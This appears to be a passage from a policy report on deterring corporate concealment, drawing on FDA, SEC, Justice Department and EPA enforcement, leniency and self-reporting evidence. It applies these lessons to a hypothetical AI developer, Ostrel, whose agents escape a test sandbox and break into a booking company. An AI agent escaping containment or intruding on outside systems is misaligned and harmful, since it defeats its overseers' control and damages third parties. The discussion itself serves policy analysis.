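The FDA's power to halt reviews came out of a scandal in the late 1980s, when makers of generic drugs bribed FDA employees and faked data. *The Application Integrity Program (AIP)* (Swit, 2017) lists the "Dyazide switch" and the "Maxzide switch" among its origins. In both, a manufacturer tested the brand-name drug instead of its own generic copy.

In *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the FDA reported that every company in the scandal that had paid agency employees had also submitted fraudulent data, and that fraud in one application usually meant fraud in others. Checking only the application in which investigators had found a lie was therefore not enough.

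Under this Application Integrity Policy, the FDA looks for a pattern of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about a company's data. If it finds one, it stops the scientific review of every affected application, including future ones, until it has checked whether the data are reliable. The halt can cover one factory or the whole company.

FDA's staff manual, *Application Integrity Policy*, describes how a company can be released from the policy. The company hires an outside consultant to look for all the wrongdoing, withdraws the questionable applications and removes the people involved from any authority over FDA matters. It then writes and carries out a plan to prevent a repeat, and FDA inspectors confirm that it has done so.

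The FDA imposes no fine when it halts reviews of a company's products, but the halt can cost the company much more than a fine would. Gibbs (2005), a lawyer for device companies, wrote in *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You* that a year or more without any reviews could hurt a company far more than some of the FDA's formal sanctions. If a company expected a new product to earn $200 million a year, a two-year halt would cost it $400 million. The penalty also grows with the number of products waiting for approval, so the FDA does not have to estimate what sum would matter to each company.

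The FDA rarely uses the full policy. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* named 11 companies after its latest change, in December 2021, and five of them had gone out of business. The FDA had added five companies since the start of 2004, the last in October 2011. Four of those five were later removed, after between 18 months and ten years. Swit, who had helped a drug company recover from the generics scandal, said that only a handful of companies had survived being listed. But prosecutions and lawsuits usually came at the same time, so nobody can tell how many companies failed because of the halt itself. The list also understates how often the FDA stops reviews. Gibbs reported that the agency's device centre frequently put unpublished "integrity holds" on single applications.

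The policy applies to careless companies as well as dishonest ones. Drug makers asked the FDA to require proof of intent, but the agency refused because sloppy work can also make data unreliable. That is a good reason to check the data, but it means the halt is only partly a penalty for deception.

The policy also does not reward companies for confessing. One commenter objected that a company that discovered fraud in its own files, and thought the FDA unlikely to find it, would have no incentive to come forward. The FDA agreed that incentives mattered but said they belonged in its policy on civil and criminal sanctions. It also declined to make a general exception for companies that cooperated. Gibbs, a lawyer, thought a company that found and aggressively corrected its own misconduct might escape the list, but the FDA had not promised this.

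The FDA can continue to review a product that is medically necessary, a likely breakthrough or in short supply. This exception protects patients but makes the policy weakest against the companies the public needs most. In 1992, Congress added a way to exclude companies and individuals from the drug approval process altogether. The FDA's published exclusion list currently includes many individuals but no companies.

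The states that regulate frontier AI do not approve models before release, so they have no review to halt. A regulator that did assess developers' safety tests would also have to decide how to handle outside testers. According to Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026), the FDA has repeatedly told device makers to independently verify results they get from other firms. Under the 1991 policy, the FDA considers whether a company knew or should have known that a contractor's data were false.

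### What hiding has cost

The table gives what companies agreed to pay governments. It leaves out compensation for patients.

| Company and year of settlement or disclosure | Conduct | Criminal charges | Criminal payment | Civil payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endovascular Technologies, 2003 | Hid device malfunctions and misled an inspector | 10 felonies | $43m | $49m |
| Guidant, 2010 | False statement and unreported correction to heart devices | 2 misdemeanours | $296m | $30m, in 2013 |
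| GlaxoSmithKline (factory), 2010 | Defective and mixed-up medicines | 1 felony | $150m | $600m |
| GlaxoSmithKline (Avandia), 2012 | Safety data missing from required reports, and allegedly misleading claims to doctors | 1 misdemeanour | $243m | $657m |
| Ranbaxy, 2013 | Substandard medicines and false test records | 7 felonies | $150m | $350m |
| Novartis's AveXis unit, 2019 | Manipulated animal data, disclosed after approval | None | None | None |

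Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a graft for repairing a weakened aorta, the body's main artery. Its sales representatives attended every operation, as the FDA had required, so the company knew about every malfunction. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003) announced that the company had filed 172 reports on the device and withheld another 2,628, including 12 about deaths.

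In July 2000, an FDA inspector asked the company for all complaints about one kind of malfunction. The company handed over a list of 55, although it knew of hundreds. Its representatives were also teaching surgeons to free a stuck device by breaking its handle, a technique that had not been tested. After a patient died in an operation that used the technique, a group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA, but it did not.

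Seven employees wrote anonymously to the FDA that October. The company admitted most of the missing reports the following March, which was cooperation rather than a self-report. It later pleaded guilty to nine felonies for selling a misbranded device and one for lying to the inspector. It paid $92.4 million, or about $35,000 for each report it had hidden.

Dentsply, which also failed to report injuries in the same period, paid far less, settling civil claims for $600,000. Dentists had told the company that its dental cement was fracturing patients' teeth, but it filed no reports with the FDA, according to the FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003*. The injuries were much less serious, and the settlement did not involve a lie to an inspector.

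The Endovascular case did not stop its parent company, Guidant, from misleading the FDA about a defibrillator. In 2002 Guidant discovered that one of its implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, could short-circuit. It corrected the fault that November. In August 2003, two months after its subsidiary pleaded guilty, Guidant falsely told the FDA that the change did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness, according to MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). The fault became public in 2005, after a 21-year-old student with one of the devices died. A different division of Guidant made the defibrillators, so this is only weak evidence that heavy penalties fail to deter, but it suggests that penalizing one subsidiary may not change how the rest of a company behaves.

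Guidant paid nearly seven times as much in criminal payments for two misdemeanours as Endovascular paid for ten felonies. The judge also put Guidant under three years of court supervision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced*. The way prosecutors calculated the fine evidently affected the amount more than whether they charged a felony.

The British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) left data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of its annual reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. Some of the data came from studies of the drug's effect on the heart. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012), prosecutors acknowledged that GSK had given the FDA the data in other forms. The offence was therefore closer to a breach of the reporting rules than to concealment. It was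 a misdemeanour that required no proof of intent.

GSK paid nearly three times as much to settle civil claims over what it told doctors about Avandia. The claims were that it had promoted the drug as good for cholesterol without well-controlled studies to support this, and as good for the heart despite warnings on the label. No court ruled on them. Together the two payments came to about $900 million, roughly 9% of the drug's American sales in the years concerned. Payments of that size would not have deterred GSK much if it had thought it had a good chance of avoiding them.

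The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, involved both failure and deception. The company had to test regularly whether its medicines stayed stable in storage, but it ran many of the tests on the same day or a few days apart and gave the FDA false dates. Courthouse News reported that its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to three felonies over substandard drugs and four over false statements. The plea came eight years after a former executive, Dinesh Thakur, first alerted the FDA. Thakur received about $49 million of the settlement, according to Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013).

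Ranbaxy paid $500 million over defective drugs and its lies about them. Three years earlier, GSK had paid $750 million over a factory in Puerto Rico that made defective drugs and mixed different tablets in the same bottle, though prosecutors did not charge it with false statements. GSK's payment was probably larger because the government had spent more on its products. The civil part of each payment came under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses when somebody bills it dishonestly. An AI developer that sold little to the government would have much less to fear from that law.

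Ranbaxy faced other penalties besides fines. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of about 30 of its drugs, and in February 2009 it applied the Application Integrity Policy to the company's plant at Paonta Sahib. Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, called this step unusual and noted that it covered only applications containing data from that plant. The plant was still on the policy's list at the end of 2021. But the FDA let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in 2011, from a factory in New Jersey.

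The AveXis case shows how lightly deception can be punished when patients need the product. AveXis, a unit of the Swiss company Novartis, made Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children with a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it in May 2019, and it sold for about $2.1 million a patient. A month later AveXis told the FDA that some of the data from tests on mice had been manipulated. The FDA said that the company had known this before the approval, and that the agency would have delayed its decision if it had known too.

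Novartis replied that it had wanted to finish its own investigation first, and that the data did not affect the treatment's safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed that Zolgensma should stay on the market but raised the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. In March 2020 Novartis said that the agency had closed the matter without further action. AveXis never appeared on the integrity list. Novartis did promise to tell the FDA within five business days of receiving any credible allegation about its data, so the case may at least lead it to report future problems sooner.

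### Whether candour was cheaper

Two companies that admitted faults in their devices paid no criminal penalty but still faced large costs. In 2001 investigators linked dialysis filters made by the American company Baxter to 53 deaths in several countries. Baxter traced the deaths to a fluid left in some filters during manufacturing, then recalled the filters and stopped making them. It set aside $189 million for the costs, about twice what Endovascular paid governments for hiding 12 deaths. The sums are not strictly comparable, because more people had died in Baxter's case and its sum included compensation and the cost of closing factories.

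Medtronic is a closer comparison with Guidant because it also made defibrillators that could short-circuit. In February 2005 it warned doctors about a battery fault that might affect up to 87,000 of the devices. It reported no deaths from the fault and later paid about $114 million to settle lawsuits. Guidant agreed to pay patients up to $240 million, on top of its $296 million criminal penalty. The fault in Guidant's devices had killed people, so it would have cost the company more even if it had been honest. Patients who sued Medtronic alleged that it had known about its fault since 2003, so its warning may have come late.

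Medtronic's bill was still only about a fifth of Guidant's $536 million. If admitting a fault cost as much as Medtronic's bill and being caught hiding one cost as much as Guidant's, a company that cared only about money would hide the fault whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below about 21%.

### Reports that never arrive

Most harm from medicines is never reported to regulators. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. A 1986 US government study found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Deception explains little of this underreporting. Doctors are busy, often cannot tell whether a drug caused a symptom, and in the United States generally have no legal duty to report suspected reactions.

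But these gaps make deception harder to detect. Endovascular also withheld about 94% of the reports it owed, and an agency that usually hears about only a small fraction of problems might not find 172 reports suspiciously few. AI regulators will have the same difficulty at first, because nobody knows how many agent escapes a developer normally has in a year.

However, the 6% figure is the share of reactions that reach regulators, not an estimate of the detection probability. A company that hides thousands of malfunctions needs many people to keep quiet, and at Endovascular seven of them did not. An escape that only Ostrel's engineer and vice-president know about is easier to hide. If the chance of discovering it were 6%, the extra penalty needed in the earlier example, where disclosure costs $50 million and the fine is $1 million, would be about $800 million. Of the companies in the table,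 only GSK paid that much over a single matter, and most of its payment was for what it told doctors.

Outside researchers brought Avandia's risks to wide attention without a leak from inside the company. In 2004, GSK settled a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused it of hiding studies of the antidepressant Paxil, and it agreed to publish summaries of its clinical trials online. In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used those summaries to calculate that Avandia increased the risk of heart attacks by 43%.

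## What do securities cases show?

A publicly traded company can lose a billion dollars, launch a product nobody buys or let hackers into its network without breaking American securities law, but it breaks the law if it misleads investors about any of these. Investors accept the risk that a business will fail, but they can only judge that risk if the company tells them the truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, therefore punishes the misstatement and leaves the failure to the market or other regulators.

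Companies can break securities law through careless misstatements as well as lies. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) explain in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* that before 1978, federal authorities mostly had to prove scienter, roughly an intent to deceive. A 1977 law then required companies to keep accurate records and let the SEC act without showing intent. Dishonesty now mainly affects how much a company pays.

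The SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists the maximum penalty for each violation. These amounts still apply because a lapse in government funding in late 2025 prevented statisticians from producing the inflation figure needed for the next increase, according to the SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026).

| Type of violation | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
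|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $11,823 | $118,225 |
| Fraud | $118,225 | $591,127 |
| Fraud that causes substantial losses or a risk of them | $236,451 | $1,182,251 |

Fraud raises the maximum penalty fivefold for a company and tenfold for a person. Deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule does the same, so avoiding outright lies is not enough to keep a company in the lowest tier. The top tier requires both dishonesty and harm, so a trivial lie carries a lower maximum than one that ruins investors.

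The fixed penalties are small. Suppose Ostrel had publicly traded shares and falsely told investors in four quarterly reports that no agent had ever left a test environment. Top-tier penalties for the four lies would total at most $4.7 million, about 1% of the $459 million that the reporting formula required when a hidden failure had a 10% chance of discovery. But a court can instead set the penalty at the company's entire gain from the violation. Between 2000 and 2013, companies in SEC disclosure cases paid an average of $57.9 million, according to *SEC Monetary Penalties Speak Very Loudly, but What Do They Say?*.

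### Four fines after the SolarWinds hack

In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The code let them into the systems of companies and government agencies that installed the update. In October 2024 the SEC fined four of those companies for what they had told investors about the intrusions. The table is based on the SEC's press release, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

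| Company | Fine | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4m | Described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions |
| Avaya | $1m | Mentioned stolen emails but not at least 145 files the hackers had reached |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the intrusion and its risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they reached |

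None of the four paid the SEC anything for letting the hackers in. Unisys paid the most, partly because the SEC also charged it with lacking proper procedures for deciding what to disclose. An AI developer could make the same mistake as Unisys if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape a sandbox after some of them already had.

It is unclear, though, whether the fines punished deception. The SEC said that each company had "negligently minimized" its intrusion, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024), which does not imply that the companies knew their disclosures were misleading. They settled without admitting or denying the charges. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2024) reports that they accused the SEC of making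 rules through enforcement and of relying on details that were not material to investors.

Their objection is stronger for Avaya and Mimecast, which had told investors about a break-in, than for Unisys, which described a real event as hypothetical. Punishing both kinds of disclosure may lead companies to disclose every detail, or to have lawyers remove any detail that could later look incomplete. The SEC had less success with its suit accusing SolarWinds itself of misleading investors about its security. A judge threw out most of that case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

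### Credit for candour

The SEC has said since 2001 that it may go easier on companies that report themselves. Its policy grew out of a case against Gisela de Leon-Meredith, the former controller of a subsidiary, who had falsified the accounts and covered it up. Within a week of learning of the problem, the parent company's auditors had reviewed it and told management, who told the board's audit committee. The company hired an outside law firm, dismissed Meredith and two supervisors, told the public and the SEC that it would correct its accounts, and gave the SEC its interview notes.

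The SEC brought a case against Meredith but not against the company, and explained why in what lawyers call the Seaboard report, after the parent company (SEC, 2001). The report lists 13 groups of questions for deciding how much credit a company deserves, including whether the misconduct was an honest mistake, how senior the people involved were, who discovered it, and whether the company volunteered information that SEC staff might not have found.

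But the SEC did not promise leniency. It said that a company could meet every criterion and still face a case, and that some harm might be too great for any cooperation to excuse. This discretion is reasonable for a regulator that has to protect investors, but a company deciding whether to confess would have to guess the reporting formula's fine for an honest report.

The Justice Department has made the consequences of self-reporting more predictable in criminal cases. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. The department's antitrust division has run a leniency programme since 1978. The policy for most other corporate crimes began in 2016 as a pilot covering only bribery of foreign officials. A company that reported itself, cooperated and repaired the problem became eligible to avoid prosecution or have its fine cut by up to half. Without a voluntary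 report, the fine could be cut by at most a quarter. In January 2023 the department's Criminal Division extended the policy to all its corporate cases, but offered only a presumption that it would not prosecute.

In May 2025 the division replaced the presumption with a commitment not to prosecute a company that voluntarily reported a crime, cooperated fully, fixed the problem promptly and gave up its profits from the crime, unless there were aggravating circumstances. If a company reported in good faith but narrowly missed the conditions, perhaps because it reported too late, prosecutors were to set the fine 75% below the bottom of the normal range.

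The Department of Justice replaced that policy in March 2026 with one for all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The new policy keeps the commitment not to prosecute but is slightly less generous to companies that narrowly miss the conditions, which now get between 50% and 75% off. It also counts more earlier offences against a company. The 2025 version counted only similar misconduct in the previous five years, while the new one counts any criminal case in the previous five years and any similar case, however old.

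Even with the commitment, staying silent can be cheaper. Suppose a company made $20 million from a crime for which the lowest normal fine is $100 million. If it reports in time, it gives up the $20 million. If it stays silent and prosecutors find out, it can still cooperate and may get a discount. AAR, an aviation company, and Albemarle, a chemicals company, each got 45% off although their reports did not qualify as voluntary and prompt. With that discount, the silent company would pay a $55 million fine and give up its $20 million, losing $75 million in all. Leaving publicity aside, reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were above about 27%. If publicity cost the company $50 million whether it reported or was caught, the chance would have to be above 56%.

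Companies that report their own misconduct will find publicity hard to avoid, because the department publishes its decisions not to prosecute. Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on whether to report, list the cost of a long investigation and the risk of lawsuits among the other reasons some stay silent. Discounts for companies that cooperate late make waiting more attractive, but without them a company would have less reason to help investigators who had already discovered its misconduct.

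An AI developer could not rely on the Justice Department's policy as it stands. A report sent only to a regulator or a state government generally does not qualify, although prosecutors may give credit for one made in good faith. If Ostrel reported a crime only to California's Office of Emergency Services, it could lose the protection it would have had by telling the Justice Department. The severity of the harm can also count as an aggravating circumstance, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). This prevents a company from escaping punishment for a disaster just by reporting it, but it also makes the policy's promise of leniency weakest for the failures that a regulator most needs to hear about.

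### Whether candour has paid

*SEC enforcement* (Files, 2012) studied companies that had corrected their published accounts, and counted those that had started an independent investigation of themselves as cooperative. After allowing for how serious the corrections were, cooperative companies were more likely to face SEC sanctions. Files suggested that their investigations may have helped the SEC build its cases. But among the 127 companies that the SEC punished, the cooperative ones paid $37.4 million less on average.

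In an earlier summary of the research, Files (2011) reported that companies that announced misconduct soon after it ended were less likely to face sanctions and paid smaller penalties. Announcing a correction in the headline of a press release had the opposite effect, possibly because it drew SEC staff's attention.

California Corporate & Securities Law's *The Calculus of Cooperation* (2011) shows how little the discount for cooperation might be worth. Suppose an internal investigation costs $2 million and raises the chance of a $40 million penalty from 10% to 20%. A company that doesn't investigate has an expected penalty of $4 million. Investigating lowers its total expected cost only if cooperation cuts the penalty by more than three quarters.

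The calculation changes once regulators are pursuing a case. Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012), in *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*, studied 1,059 cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought against companies or their employees between 1978 and 2011. Credit for cooperation raised the chance that regulators would charge the company itself from 75.7% to 87.5% but cut the penalty by about 35%. Combining the two effects suggests that cooperation reduced a company's expected penalty by about a quarter. The dollar savings are less certain, since this version of the research put the average at $6 million, while Files, Rasmussen and Martin (2012), using 1,162 cases, put it at $25.5 million.

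Together, the studies suggest that cooperating benefited companies that regulators had already found but could be a bad choice for those they had not. A regulator that wants to learn about hidden failures needs to make cooperating worthwhile for the companies it has not found.

In 2010 the SEC wrote its cooperation policies into its enforcement manual and began to publish agreements with companies and explain in more detail why it had given credit for cooperation. *On the SEC's 2010 Enforcement Cooperation Program* (Leone, Li and Liu, 2020) compares companies that corrected inflated earnings before and after these changes. It scores each company on four actions: investigating itself, reporting promptly, disclosing prominently and replacing executives.

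| Effect of one more point on the cooperation score | 2002–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of SEC enforcement | 4.2% higher | 4.6% lower |
| Penalty | $2.04m higher | $2.55m lower |

The reversal is the best evidence from securities law that a regulator can make candour worthwhile for companies by explaining its terms. However, this evidence comes from comparing only two periods, and the SEC was changing in other ways after the financial crisis. In 2010, for example, Congress created large rewards for whistleblowers. The score covers what companies did in public, which may differ from how much they helped SEC staff in private.

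Companies seem to have responded to the new terms. After 2010 they replaced executives more often but carried out fewer independent investigations. Leone and colleagues found that the SEC still penalised companies that investigated themselves without passing on the results, so a company might reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to investigate. For an AI regulator, that would be a bad trade, because other developers would not learn why the agents escaped if the company dismissed the vice-president without investigating.

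### What the market takes away

Fines are a small part of what a company loses when investors learn that it has misreported its accounts. Karpoff and colleagues followed all 585 companies that faced federal enforcement over their records between 1978 and 2002. Fines and legal settlements averaged $23.5 million a company, and only 231 of the companies paid any. But all 585 together lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the misreporting came out.

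Some of that loss only corrected a price that had been too high. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction, 8.8% to expected legal penalties and the remaining two thirds to damaged reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer worse terms in future. A company worth $1 billion would therefore lose $380 million, with about $93 million from the correction, $33 million from expected penalties and $253 million from damaged reputation.

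The reputation figure is what remained after the researchers subtracted the other two, so it could include losses unrelated to trust, such as the time managers spend on lawsuits. Even if the true figure is half as large, lost reputation cost these companies far more than the law did.

Companies can lose much less by disclosing a problem themselves than by being caught hiding it. The share price of the company in the Seaboard case did not fall when it announced that its accounts were wrong, or when it published the corrected ones. That is one company with a fairly small problem, but it suggests that being caught lying costs more than confessing, which would reduce the extra penalty a regulator needs. In the reporting formula, Ostrel loses $51 million if it reports and has a 10% chance of being found out if it doesn't. If exposure cost it about $509 million, it would report without any extra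 penalty. A developer worth $2 billion would lose about that much if its reputation suffered as badly as those of the companies in the study.

However, those losses did not stop 585 companies from misreporting, perhaps because managers underestimated the chance of discovery or put their own bonuses first.

The market may also punish a company less when its victims are outsiders. Karpoff and two other colleagues studied companies that broke environmental laws and found no clear loss of reputation beyond the legal penalties, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. Companies that cheat investors or customers need those people's trust to stay in business, while a polluter may never deal with the people living downstream. When Ostrel's agents break into a booking company, Ostrel is in the polluter's position. Its customers might stay even if it had lied about the break-in, as long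 as its products still worked for them. Because the market is more likely to punish a developer for lying about its products than for lying to a regulator about harm to strangers, a regulator should not count on the market to deter the second kind of lie.

### Arthur Andersen

A penalty for deception can destroy a company, as the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose profits turned out to be largely fictitious. In the autumn of 2001, as Enron's troubles became public, Andersen told its staff to follow the firm's document policy, and they destroyed large quantities of Enron papers. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction that June.

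The judge fined Andersen $500,000. By then the fine hardly mattered, because clients had left after the indictment and a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies. Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that the firm shrank from 28,000 American employees to a very small staff. Most of the 28,000 had never worked on Enron's accounts.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction. The trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Electronic Discovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the Court's remark that it was "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) adds that prosecutors had to connect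 the shredding to a particular official proceeding. The ruling did not declare Andersen innocent, and it came too late to save the firm.

Andersen's case is the opposite of the deterrence trap, in which no fine that a company can pay is large enough to deter it. Andersen's fine was modest, but the firm lost its whole business because an auditor depends almost entirely on being trusted. An AI developer has products that people would still want after a scandal, so an indictment would probably not destroy it as quickly. But if a conviction automatically barred it from government contracts or from releasing models, the company might collapse before a court could correct an error.

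A regulator should therefore prove scienter before it imposes an irreversible penalty. It can impose reversible measures sooner, such as putting outside engineers in charge of a developer's agent tests while a court decides whether the developer lied.

### The frauds that new auditors found

Andersen's collapse helped researchers estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard at accounts that Andersen had approved. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this scrutiny as a natural experiment. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra frauds found among them were ones that normal scrutiny would have missed.

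"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year. It compares frauds exposed at other companies with those exposed at Arthur Andersen's former clients, which had to hire new auditors after the firm collapsed. The new auditors presumably missed some frauds, so the true share that comes to light may be lower. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were typical, which is open to doubt because the firm had approved Enron's accounts. If they were unusually dishonest, normal scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds.

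Karpoff and colleagues had earlier made a rougher estimate by dividing enforcement cases by the number of companies that corrected their accounts. That gave a detection rate of about 40%, or 80% if half the companies had corrected innocent errors. But this method leaves out most undiscovered frauds, because they usually lead to no correction.

If the chance of detection is one third, the extra penalty needed to make Ostrel report in the earlier example would be $102 million. The penalty needed for real AI developers may well be higher, because few outsiders examine their logs. Public companies have auditors, analysts and investors who profit by spotting false accounts, and two thirds of frauds still seem to escape them.

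An AI regulator could have outsiders recheck safety audits without first destroying a company. It could require each developer to change its outside safety auditor every few years, so that every auditor knew a successor would check its work.

### When risk reports meet investor statements

The new state AI laws will create records that investors can compare with what developers have told them. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, point out in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that New York will require confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, as California does. Connecticut will require large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous warnings from staff.

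Suppose Ostrel's directors read in March that several engineers consider the sandbox unsafe, and in April the company tells investors that its test environments are secure. The March summary would be evidence that the directors knew otherwise. Prosecutors had no such evidence against Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot acquitted by a jury, because knowledge of the 737 MAX's software was spread across the company. Connecticut's rule brings such knowledge to the people who approve public statements.

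Investors sued General Motors and Cruise in December 2023, alleging that the companies had misled them about Cruise's technology and the San Francisco crash. In March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared Cruise's public account with regulators' records and found the differences enough to support allegations of falsehood and scienter. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

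These lawsuits could cost a developer far more than a state fine. If a developer worth $100 billion lost 1% of its value when investors learned that it had hidden an escape, its shareholders would lose $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. Investors might not recover all of it, but a settlement for a tenth of the loss would still be a hundred times that maximum.

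The records may be hard to get, though. The summaries are confidential, and investors who sue for securities fraud generally cannot demand a company's documents until a judge lets the case proceed. Cruise's investors could draw on what California's regulators made public when they suspended Cruise's permits. The SEC could demand the summaries, but only if it had some reason to look.

The risk of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to say less. In the Cruise case, the judge allowed claims based on "Level 4", which has a technical definition, but not those based on "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public and to check investor statements for words such as "all" and "every". A developer that says it takes safety seriously is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that says it tests every model for loss of control, although the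 second statement tells the public much more. Staff may also make the internal summaries vaguer if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them.

Securities law also protects only investors, and only against misstatements that would matter to them. If Ostrel lied about the passwords its agents had copied, and a reasonable investor would not have cared, neither its shareholders nor the booking company's customers would have a securities claim.

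## Do companies report more when hiding costs more?

Companies report more of their failures when they expect to be caught, which is the best-supported finding in the research on self-reporting. Leniency also brings in reports, but mostly of minor breaches, unless the people involved have reason to fear that someone else will confess first. No study appears to have isolated the effect of a heavier penalty for lying.

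In the reporting formula, leniency lowers s, the fine for a confession. A penalty for hiding raises c, and inspection raises p, the probability of detection. Real policies usually change two of these variables at once.

### Polluters that confessed

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which reduces penalties for facilities that report their own violations, has produced the most evidence on leniency. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

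Fear of inspection seems to have prompted many companies to confess. Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed the research in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* and cited their own companion study, which found that facilities were more likely to confess if the agency had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Other researchers found more confessions in industries and regions with many inspections. But another analysis of the policy found no sign that inspections or enforcement actions made companies use it more.

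The agency sometimes deliberately combined leniency with more frequent inspections. It wrote to small steel mills inviting them to report violations under the audit policy before it and the states began inspecting such mills more often. An AI regulator could similarly announce that it would examine every developer's test logs in the autumn and offer leniency for violations reported before then.

Many of the confessions concerned minor paperwork violations, such as a missing report or a badly labelled container. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared the confessions with the violations that the agency found itself and concluded that companies mostly reported minor ones. This is partly because the policy excluded seriously harmful violations from leniency. If Ostrel could get leniency only for harmless escapes, it would mainly report those.

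Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether companies that confessed then behaved better. They used inspection records from 1991 to 2003 for facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks and overfilled tanks, which regular checks should prevent. On average, facilities that confessed went on to have fewer of these releases, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but they found no evidence of either among those with poor records.

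The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded that facilities that confessed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. However, a separate study of 178 chemical plants found that plants that used the policy had much the same emissions afterwards as plants that did not, and that formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction. None of these studies randomly assigned facilities to confess, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who were already trying harder.

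Toffel and Short explained their results by treating a confession as a signal that a company is well run, since it invites scrutiny that a badly run plant could not withstand. One former lawyer at the agency told them the opposite, that staff tended to see a confession as a "red flag". A very heavy penalty for hiding would weaken the signal in either case. If it made every company confess, a confession would no longer distinguish the careful ones, and the regulator would have less reason to ease its inspections of them.

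Threats may also lead companies to confess without changing much. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later work in which Short found that companies kept their promises to police themselves only under certain conditions, and that close monitoring helped more than explicit warnings. The letter to the steel mills may therefore have been better at getting reports than at getting lasting changes.

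### Why cartels confess

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from price-fixing. In 1993 the US Justice Department changed its leniency programme so that the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began would automatically escape prosecution, and one that confessed later still might. Applications rose more than tenfold by 2001.

A rise in confessions could mean that the leniency programme was exposing more cartels or that there were more cartels to expose. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to separate the two using every federal cartel case over 20 years. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it begins and then fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. The cases fitted this pattern, and the estimates implied that cartels formed at a rate roughly 60% lower than before and were detected at a rate roughly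 60% higher.

Those figures depend on a model of how cartels form and collapse, since nobody can count the ones that were never found. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Harrington's 2012 review of the research cited a study that found no evidence that the European Union's leniency programme made collusion harder. *Busted! Now What* (Dong, Massa and Žaldokas, 2014) compared countries that adopted leniency laws at different times between 1990 and 2012. Convictions rose and the affected companies' profit margins fell, which suggests that cartels lost some of their power over prices. But companies also bought more of their competitors, possibly as a legal substitute for colluding with them.

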